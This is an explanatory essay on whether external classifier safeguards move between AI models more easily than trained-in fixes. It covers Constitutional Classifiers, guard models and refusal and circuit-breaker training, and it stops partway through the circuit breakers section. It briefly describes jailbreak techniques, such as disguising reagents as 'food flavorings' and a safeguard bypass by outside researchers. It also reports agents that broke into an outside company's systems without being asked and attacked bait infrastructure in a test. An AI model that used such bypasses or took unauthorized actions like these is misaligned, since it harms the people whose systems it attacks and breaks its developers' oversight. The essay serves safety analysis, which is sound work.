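# Whether external classifier safeguards move between AI models more easily than fixes trained into the weights

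## Safeguards around a model and safeguards inside it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build chat assistants and software agents on these models, and they can limit the harm from these products in two broad ways. They can add external safeguards, which are separate components that check the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block, reroute or report them. They can also use trained-in fixes, which are further training to make the model itself behave more safely. OpenAI and Anthropic do both.

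*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts, separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external safeguards that monitor and control a system while people use it. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a classifier for moderating prompts and answers, makes the same distinction.

Safeguards around a model seem easier for one company to adopt from another than safeguards inside it. Any company could apparently put a text filter in front of any model, whereas training a model to behave better changes only that model. If external safeguards do move more easily, protection against people who abuse AI models should spread through the industry faster than fixes for models that go wrong on their own. Whether they do depends on how companies build models and where in a working product a safeguard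 can sit.

### How training produces the weights

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and these weights make up most of the model. A leading model has billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand.

In pre-training, the developer trains the network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months and, according to Bengio and colleagues, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests.

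Post-training shapes how the model behaves. The developer may fine-tune the model on example conversations, then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human annotators or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. If annotators rate a refusal to explain bomb-making above a helpful explanation, training makes the model more likely to refuse. The developer doesn't add a separate component for refusals, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry and French.

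No two developers have the same training pipeline, which consists of data, architecture, tokenizer and training stages. Developers collect and filter their own data, so one may remove virology papers that another keeps. They also choose their own architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers), and a weight in one model has no counterpart in a model of a different shape. Even two runs of the same design end with different values for the same weights if they start from different random values. One model's tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments that the network processes, may keep a word whole while another's splits it into three.

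Rewards differ too, and they matter most for safety. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards staff discuss with the fine-tuning teams what Claude should and shouldn't do. When tests turn up harmful outputs, the teams can update the reward models, the programs that score Claude's answers during training. A rival with different reward models and a different base model cannot apply that update as it stands and would have to work out an equivalent.

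### The path of a request

When a user asks a chat assistant to write a program that steals passwords, the request goes to a system, of which the model is one part. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The developer adds filters when assembling the system, after the model's weights exist.

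A request may first go through an input check. This is often a guard model, a language model that classifies whether a prompt or response breaks a policy. Anthropic uses prompted and fine-tuned versions of Claude as classifiers and can run several at once, each looking for a different type of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to create malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. In a narrower set of cases, Anthropic stops the answer altogether.

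If the request gets through, the model processes it. Each layer computes intermediate numbers, called activations, and the model finally outputs either the program or a refusal. A refusal at this point is ordinary output produced by the weights, so the model would still refuse if someone removed every filter.

An output check can then examine the answer before or while the user sees it. A check that reads only the answer can miss harmful content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless unless it was read with the question. Anthropic therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which assesses a response together with its prompt.

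Safeguards for an agent, a model that runs commands and uses other software, can also check its actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes a set of classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. When software calls the model directly, the task ends.

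The last group of safeguards applies to the user's account. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that a provider may warn, temporarily restrict or ban someone whose requests a filter keeps blocking. Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries, which can reveal an influence operation whose separate messages all look innocent. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains that later review is easier because a reviewer who can see all of an account's queries, possibly hundreds, has far more information than a filter that must decide on one.

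In practice, these stages are not fully separate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The stricter refusals are trained into the weights, but they depend on a flag that comes from outside the model.

### Misuse and misalignment

The would-be password thief is an example of misuse, in which a person uses a model for a harmful purpose and the model does what that person wants. In misalignment, a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend.

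In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack software, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. OpenAI then built a simulation with bait targets to test whether a model given the hardest tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, went after the bait targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Both figures come from OpenAI's own test and describe behavior under artificial conditions.

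The same attack code could result from misuse or misalignment, but the bad intention or error lies in a different place in each case, so a safeguard has to look for different things. A misuse filter can often start from what a person asked, while a misalignment monitor has to compare what the model is doing with what anyone authorized.

### Copied, adjusted, rebuilt

People may say a safeguard "transfers" from one model to another whether the second model's developer has to do a little work or a lot.

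To copy a safeguard, meaning to use it unchanged, a developer needs the component itself, which in practice is a guard model with published weights or a commercial filtering service. *GR-SAP* (2026), a study of how to preserve a model's safety training during later fine-tuning, used two ready-made guard models, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, to score the answers of four models from different developers. Across four sets of test prompts, WildGuard gave OLMo2 an average harmfulness score of 0.60% and Mistral 37.25%, and the two guard models' scores showed consistent trends. Copying is therefore at least possible, but the study used the guard models only to measure harmfulness, not to block anything. Their agreement is also limited evidence that they were accurate, since two classifiers can share the same blind spots.

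Even copying a guard model to a new system takes some adaptation. *UniGuard* (2026), which compares a new guard model with several published ones, had to convert some models' labels to "safe" or "unsafe" before comparing them. A company with its own usage policy would find this harder, since a borrowed guard model's categories reflect someone else's rules. The guard model also has to be connected to the rest of the system. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists complex integration and extra model calls among the drawbacks of commercial guardrail products, with slower answers as one result.

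Adjusting means keeping the component but re-tuning it for the new model. Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the system blocks. To choose well, the receiving developer needs test data that includes harmful requests with its own model's answers and a good deal of ordinary traffic. Only ordinary traffic shows how often the filter will block harmless requests. The developer may also train the classifier further on this data.

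To rebuild another company's safeguard, a developer needs only the method from that company and supplies its own data, computing power and staff. This is the realistic way to get much of what the leading companies run. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are versions of Claude, whose weights the company does not release, so a competitor cannot copy them. But a competitor can read how Anthropic made its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules.

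### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the case for expecting misuse defenses to spread more easily runs as follows.

1. External safeguards read text.
2. Every language model takes in text and gives out text, so a safeguard that reads text can work with any of them.
3. A trained-in fix exists only in the particular weights that the training changed.
4. Defenses against misuse are mostly external safeguards, and fixes for misalignment are mostly trained in.
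5. So defenses against misuse spread between developers more easily than fixes for misalignment.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. Its parts come from different people writing for different purposes, and none of them should be credited with the conclusion. Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues come close to the premise about weights in *Aligners*, where they write that alignment "needs to be repeated for every LLM". In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and his co-author argue that defenses against misuse must lie primarily outside models, because a model asked to write an email has no information about whether it will carry a malicious link. However, they often have in mind defenses much further from the model, such as the spam scanner on the victim's side, and they do not discuss moving safeguards between developers. The research group FAR.AI comes nearer to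 the conclusion in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for misuse safeguards made up entirely of defenses that peer developers already use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of safeguard but do not rank them by how easily they move between models.

The premise that external safeguards read text does not hold for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations instead. Anthropic's newest system screens all traffic with one, and OpenAI added activation classifiers to its defenses with GPT-5.6. Unlike text, activations have no common format across models.

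A classifier trained on one model's writing might do badly on another's, even though language models work in text almost by definition. Two models may phrase the same dangerous answer differently, write different amounts, or call on other software in different ways.

The premise about weights is plausible for the main techniques. Refusal training, unlearning (which suppresses chosen knowledge) and circuit breakers (which disrupt a model's internal processing of harmful content) all change the weights. But a developer that cannot use another's weights may still adopt the recipe or the training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one such recipe, and Bengio and colleagues call it the principal paradigm for fine-tuning AI models.

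The pairing of misuse with external safeguards and misalignment with training has exceptions in both directions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the higher rate. OpenAI also uses external misalignment monitoring on all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, even though it regards the model's alignment as "the primary lever" against misaligned behavior. Ngweta and colleagues went further and proposed separate "aligner" models that could align any language model from outside.

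Finally, a safeguard that could move easily may still stay where it is if its owner keeps it secret or other companies see no reason to pay for it. In a 2025 forum thread under a job advertisement, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, one commenter took the opposite view to the conclusion above, writing that preventing misuse at Anthropic "likely won't transfer to other companies", while its work on misalignment might well improve safety at several. A member of the hiring team replied that Anthropic's actions had influenced him in his previous job at Google DeepMind. Another participant saw clear ways for the work to spread if Anthropic kept publishing its safeguards research, though other companies would then be rebuilding the safeguards rather than copying them. A further reply linked the two kinds of work, giving the potential contribution of safeguards against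 misalignment as the main reason to work on them at all.

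## The case that external classifiers can be moved from model to model

Classifiers that read only text seem the most likely to work with any model, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers* how the company makes them, except for some details they withheld for security. The guarded model plays very little part in making the classifiers.

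### From a list of rules to a working filter

Anthropic starts with a document it calls a constitution, which lists in ordinary language the kinds of content the classifier should block or allow. In a constitution about chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted list essential because it limits how often the classifier blocks harmless questions.

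A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to be useful but not to refuse, because an ordinary chat model would refuse to write many of the harmful examples. The helpful-only model writes requests covering all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. Anthropic varies the examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them, and it has a model invent new attacks based on known ones. It also adds a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors rather than customers.

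Next, Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer and has the harder job, since it must judge an answer that isn't finished yet. Anthropic gives it an extra component that estimates, after each token (a fragment of text), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Training minimizes this quantity:

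$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of a $T$-token answer, and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The sum penalizes the classifier at every position for a prediction that is far from the right label. The other term is the ordinary error in predicting the next token, weighted by $\lambda$. The classifier learns only from tokens and labels, and no term in the formula refers to the model that wrote the answer.

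The system can't undo a decision to cut off an answer, so a single high score is enough to end the response. To account for this in training, Sharma and colleagues first scored the classifier on its estimate at the current token, then gradually shifted to its highest estimate so far. Using the highest estimate from the start could have made training unstable, because only one token in each answer would then determine the correction.

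Anthropic used people's conversations with ChatGPT to help decide when its filters for Claude should block. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set without exceeding certain limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For the next generation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a simpler rule and set the threshold so that a system refused 0.1% of WildChat.

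The output classifier scores the guarded model's answer as the model writes it, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. During Anthropic's first large test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had beaten the classifiers completely. A company that adopted somebody else's classifier could make the same kind of mistake when connecting it to its own products.

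Anthropic doesn't need the guarded model's weights at any step of building the classifier. It needs a policy, a helpful-only model to write harmful examples, a model to fine-tune, and ordinary traffic for setting the threshold. The helpful-only model is the least common of these, but it doesn't have to be related to the guarded model. Different tokenizers are no great obstacle either, since software can turn the guarded model's tokens back into text for the classifier to tokenize in its own way. The method therefore supports the premise that a safeguard that reads text can be attached to any language model, but it doesn't establish that the safeguard will perform equally well on all of them.

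### The first version

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, neither of which is still in use. The first was a prototype whose classifiers Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. Anthropic tested it with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Each tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 a report. Anthropic was mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all the questions in a field. Someone building a weapon would need help with many steps, so an attack that works on only one question would be much less useful.

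Graders compared each answer with what a helpful-only model would have written. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the helpful-only model. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

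However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. That made it too restrictive to sell, and a filter that refuses so much traffic will also block many attacks.

For the second version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. It also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and used them to guard a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, including some types of attack absent from the classifiers' training data. According to figures Anthropic gave later, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and by more on questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running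 the model. Anthropic has acknowledged that a bug bounty participant eventually found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

The second version's classifiers were built from Haiku instead of Sonnet, yet they still stopped most attacks on Sonnet, the larger model. That matters more here than the exact percentages. But Haiku and Sonnet are closely related models from the same developer, so the result gives little evidence of how well the classifiers would protect another developer's model.

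### Comparing classifiers that guard different models

Anthropic's most direct statement on whether the guarded model matters is in a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. They compared an older system, which had separate input and output classifiers, with a newer exchange classifier. The older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, a larger and more capable model. Normally, this would make it impossible to tell whether the classifier or the model had made the difference. They wrote that they didn't expect the difference in models to matter much, since earlier work had shown that the classifier's robustness largely determines that of the whole system.

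The earlier work contains evidence for this. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the bug bounty prompts against several versions of the system. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had reworded their questions until there was little harm left in them. But the automated test on chemical weapons had similar results. Anthropic had chosen prompts that worked on a helpful-only model, and safety training stopped only 14% of them, while the classifiers stopped most of the rest.

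If the classifiers provide nearly all the protection, replacing the model they guard should have little effect on safety. A developer could then reuse a classifier, along with much of the evidence that it works, and avoid a lot of testing. This is probably the best argument for portability in Anthropic's research.

The claim that classifiers can be moved between models is still an inference, because neither paper reports an experiment that kept a classifier fixed and changed only the model behind it. Sharma and colleagues measured the contribution of safety training on one generation of Claude, and that contribution might differ in a model with much stronger or weaker safety training.

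The same classifier might also leave more risk when it guards a more capable model. Attacks that get past a classifier tend to make the guarded model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A stronger model could lose as much and still give a dangerous answer.

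The results of the comparison are inconclusive. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 attempts, or 0.0187 per thousand, and 2 in the exchange classifier's system in 226,000 attempts, or 0.0089 per thousand. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if the attack answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. With only two vulnerabilities found in the exchange classifier's system, chance could explain much of the gap, but it could just as easily hide an effect of the guarded model.

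The same experiment is encouraging for portability because Cunningham and colleagues did no special training to make the exchange classifier. They took an input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 to read prompts, and had it read whole exchanges. It then judged answers from Opus 4 without any training for that task, and Anthropic only had to set its threshold. This is close to copying a safeguard, though within one company's family of models.

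### One model, two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a product line that depends on being able to take safeguards off a model and put them back. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with a new set of classifiers. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure, and Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. The company also planned to offer some biologists a third version, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

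Anthropic had a strong reason to separate the two products. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card covering both, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had offered its earlier Mythos model only to selected partners, but Fable 5's classifiers allowed the company to sell a model of that class to everyone.

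According to the launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The cybersecurity tasks include writing attack code and wider hacking work. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5's classifiers cover most requests in the field. Distillation is the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model.

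When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, responds in place of Fable 5, and the system tells the user about the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, because a biology student whose question triggers the filter still gets a competent answer. It also lets Anthropic set the filters more strictly than it could if every alarm ended the conversation.

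Anthropic did set the filters strictly. For an earlier system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% of queries. A session can contain many queries, so that rate isn't directly comparable with the per-session figure for Fable 5, but Fable 5's filters clearly covered a much wider range of requests. Anthropic admitted at launch that they would sometimes catch harmless requests and frustrate some users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, an early user reported rarely encountering the classifiers.

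That user's more serious complaint was about secrecy. The commentary lists frontier model development, rather than distillation, as the third trigger. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic had planned to alter such requests or steer the model's answers without telling the user. After strong objections, Anthropic replaced this plan in less than 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

The product split shows that Anthropic's main safeguards against misuse can be separated from the model, even for just one subject area and one group of customers. Trained-in fixes can't be separated this way. In later tests without the product safeguards or any system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%. These rates are nearly the same, as expected, since both products have the same safety training in their weights.

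SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that two security companies tested Fable 5's safeguards on a different model, Opus 4.8. 10a Labs tried for 20 hours to get ransomware out of this combination and failed. Trajectory Labs exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser after five days of work. The tests show that Anthropic could run safeguards designed for one model on another, but it is hard to tell from two short tests whether the safeguards worked equally well on both.

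Anthropic reported that testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards as a whole without finding a universal jailbreak. It also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

### A new classifier in under three weeks

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both products and ordered Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

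Before access returned on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report, and says the reported technique now fails in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

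Anthropic describes this repair as a change to the classifier, not the model. Service returned less than three weeks after the government's order, and the customers' model could presumably stay as it was. Retraining a model to refuse the same requests would also have meant checking that the training hadn't damaged anything else. This speed is one of the main practical advantages of an external safeguard, although the false alarms show that a quick repair can also flag harmless requests.

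Anthropic soon explained how it draws the line. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aim to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
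| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests and block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, log analysis | Aim to allow everything |

Many false alarms come from a deliberate "safety margin". Anthropic sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It can adjust this margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. None of these categories is specific to Claude, so another developer could adopt the same list, though it might choose to block more or fewer requests. For example, whether a high-risk dual-use request is harmful depends on who is asking, so a company that already verifies its customers could reasonably allow more of them.

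### What carried over to Fable 5.1

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic replaced the pair with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These also share one set of weights, but the weights are those of a new model, so the release shows what happens to external safeguards when the underlying model changes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new pair states that the company deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic had already updated those safeguards in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could then ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic made this change while Fable 5 was still its current model, so reducing the false alarms did not require a better model.

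The word "same" could mean that Anthropic placed identical classifiers in front of the new model, or that it applied the same policy with classifiers re-tuned for Fable 5.1. Anthropic copied the safeguard only if the classifiers were identical. In either case, it judged that its protection for one model was suitable for the next, even though it considered the new model somewhat more capable in biology.

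The cybersecurity safeguards changed more. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 often couldn't do. Its safeguards still block it from looking for them in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers because they often don't have the source code. Anthropic claims on its launch page, *Made with Fable 5.1*, that there are 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than before. It attributes part of this drop to the new rule on vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure improvement in the classifier alone. Because the new model is more capable at hacking, Anthropic also kept a wider safety margin than it uses for its general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most Anthropic products.

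The revised safeguards held up well in tests by outside companies. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions the testers did get one with help from a second, less capable model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. In Anthropic's own automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

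The first stage of the cybersecurity system is an activation probe, so that part of the protection can't simply move to another model. The second stage is a separate language model that judges the exchange.

All of these examples come from Anthropic, which wrote the policies, owns both the classifiers and the guarded models, knows how its models tend to phrase things, and can test a new combination before customers see it. A competitor would have none of these advantages. The record from Haiku to Fable 5.1 is good evidence that a developer can carry its external safeguards through several generations of its own models. Guard models that developers publish for others to use are better examples of movement between companies.

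### Guard models for anyone's system

Meta released an early external classifier, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Meta fine-tuned it from its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using about 14,000 labeled prompts and responses, to recognize six categories of harm. Anyone could download the weights and use the classifier with any developer's chatbot. Meta wrote the categories into the instructions that accompany each request, so users could try a different list without further training.

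Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, checks images as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, covers 119 languages and comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token as it appears, much as Anthropic's output classifier does. Other designs, including UniGuard and GLiGuard, have followed in 2026.

These classifiers are designed to be copied, and their use in GR-SAP showed that they need little connection with the system they check. However, they can make more errors on text unlike their training data.

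A guard model with one fixed set of categories can't suit both a children's education company and a security firm. OpenAI addressed this in October 2025 by releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard models. The operator gives either model a written policy along with the content to check. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict with an explanation.

Suppose a games forum wants to ban posts that advertise cheating software. It would have to collect and label examples to retrain a conventional classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it can write a rule and include it in the next request. If the rule catches ordinary discussions of game strategy, a moderator can read the model's explanations and reword the rule. The forum can switch chatbots or change its policy without retraining the guard model.

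gpt-oss-safeguard keeps its rules in a separate document, which an operator could later give to a different guard model. This goes a step further than Anthropic's method, which also starts from written rules but turns them into thousands of examples and trains a Constitutional Classifier on those. If the rules change substantially, Anthropic has to generate new data and train the classifier again.

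OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if they labeled it correctly under every policy. Both sizes did better on this test than gpt-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's leading reasoning models, but scored slightly below it on ToxicChat, a public test built from real conversations with a chatbot. These tests measure how well models classify a fixed set of texts, not how much harm they would prevent if placed in front of a particular chatbot or how well they would withstand thousands of hours of determined attack.

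The flexibility of OpenAI's classifier has drawbacks. The larger version has about 117 billion parameters and needs a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller one, with about 21 billion, can run in 16 gigabytes. Both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes time and computing power for every item they check. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate on a complex risk. A company with a stable policy and plenty of data may therefore do better by training its own classifier.

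OpenAI limits how much computing power safety reasoning uses in its own products by first using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs closer review. Even so, it reported that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

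## The case that trained-in fixes must be made again for each model

Anthropic's output classifier is trained on text and labels, and its training formula has no term for the model it will guard. Trained-in fixes such as refusal training, circuit breakers and unlearning instead adjust the weights of one particular model, and their formulas mostly compare the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original. This dependence on a particular model is the main technical reason to expect that developers must redo the fix for each new model.

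### Refusal training

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe training models to refuse harmful requests as the primary safeguard against malicious use. The developer begins with example conversations. If the prompt asks for a nerve agent recipe, the example answer is a refusal. If the prompt asks how nerve agents affect the body, the example answer is an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning makes these answers more probable by minimizing

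$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token.

Developers usually add comparisons. An annotator, or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model on many such choices and then adjusts the language model to maximize

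$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training prompts and the model's current answers to them. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, training could produce strange text that happens to score well.

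Another widely used method, according to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs no separate reward model and learns from the pairs themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

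The average is now over the collected pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, such as a refusal, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable than it was in the copy, or as the harmful answer becomes less probable.

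Whichever formula the developer uses, training changes the weights in small steps. For a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the simplest version of a step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. When the developer maximizes a score such as $J$, the minus sign becomes a plus. The slope for any one weight depends on the current values of the others, so the same refusal example produces different corrections in different models. At the end, the fix is the sum of all these corrections, spread over the network.

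The examples and principles behind the training are much easier to separate from the model. For Claude 4, for instance, Anthropic used human feedback, training for selected character traits, and Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI is based on written principles that any company could use, including some from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### Circuit breakers

Refusal training rewards the right output, but Zou and colleagues argue that the model can still enter harmful internal states. Once a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can respond as if it had never learned to refuse. Their 2024 alternative, circuit breakers, targets the model's activations instead.

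The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful material, which the team got by prompting an uncensored model for harmful requests and answers. The retain set consists of ordinary conversations that the model should go on handling as before. The developer runs the same text through a frozen copy of the model and a trainable copy, and compares their activations at chosen layers. For harmful text the loss is

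$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_s)\cdot \mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_s)}{\|\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_s)\|_2\,\|\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_s)\|_2}\right)$$

and for ordinary text it is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\|\mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\mathcal{M}_{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

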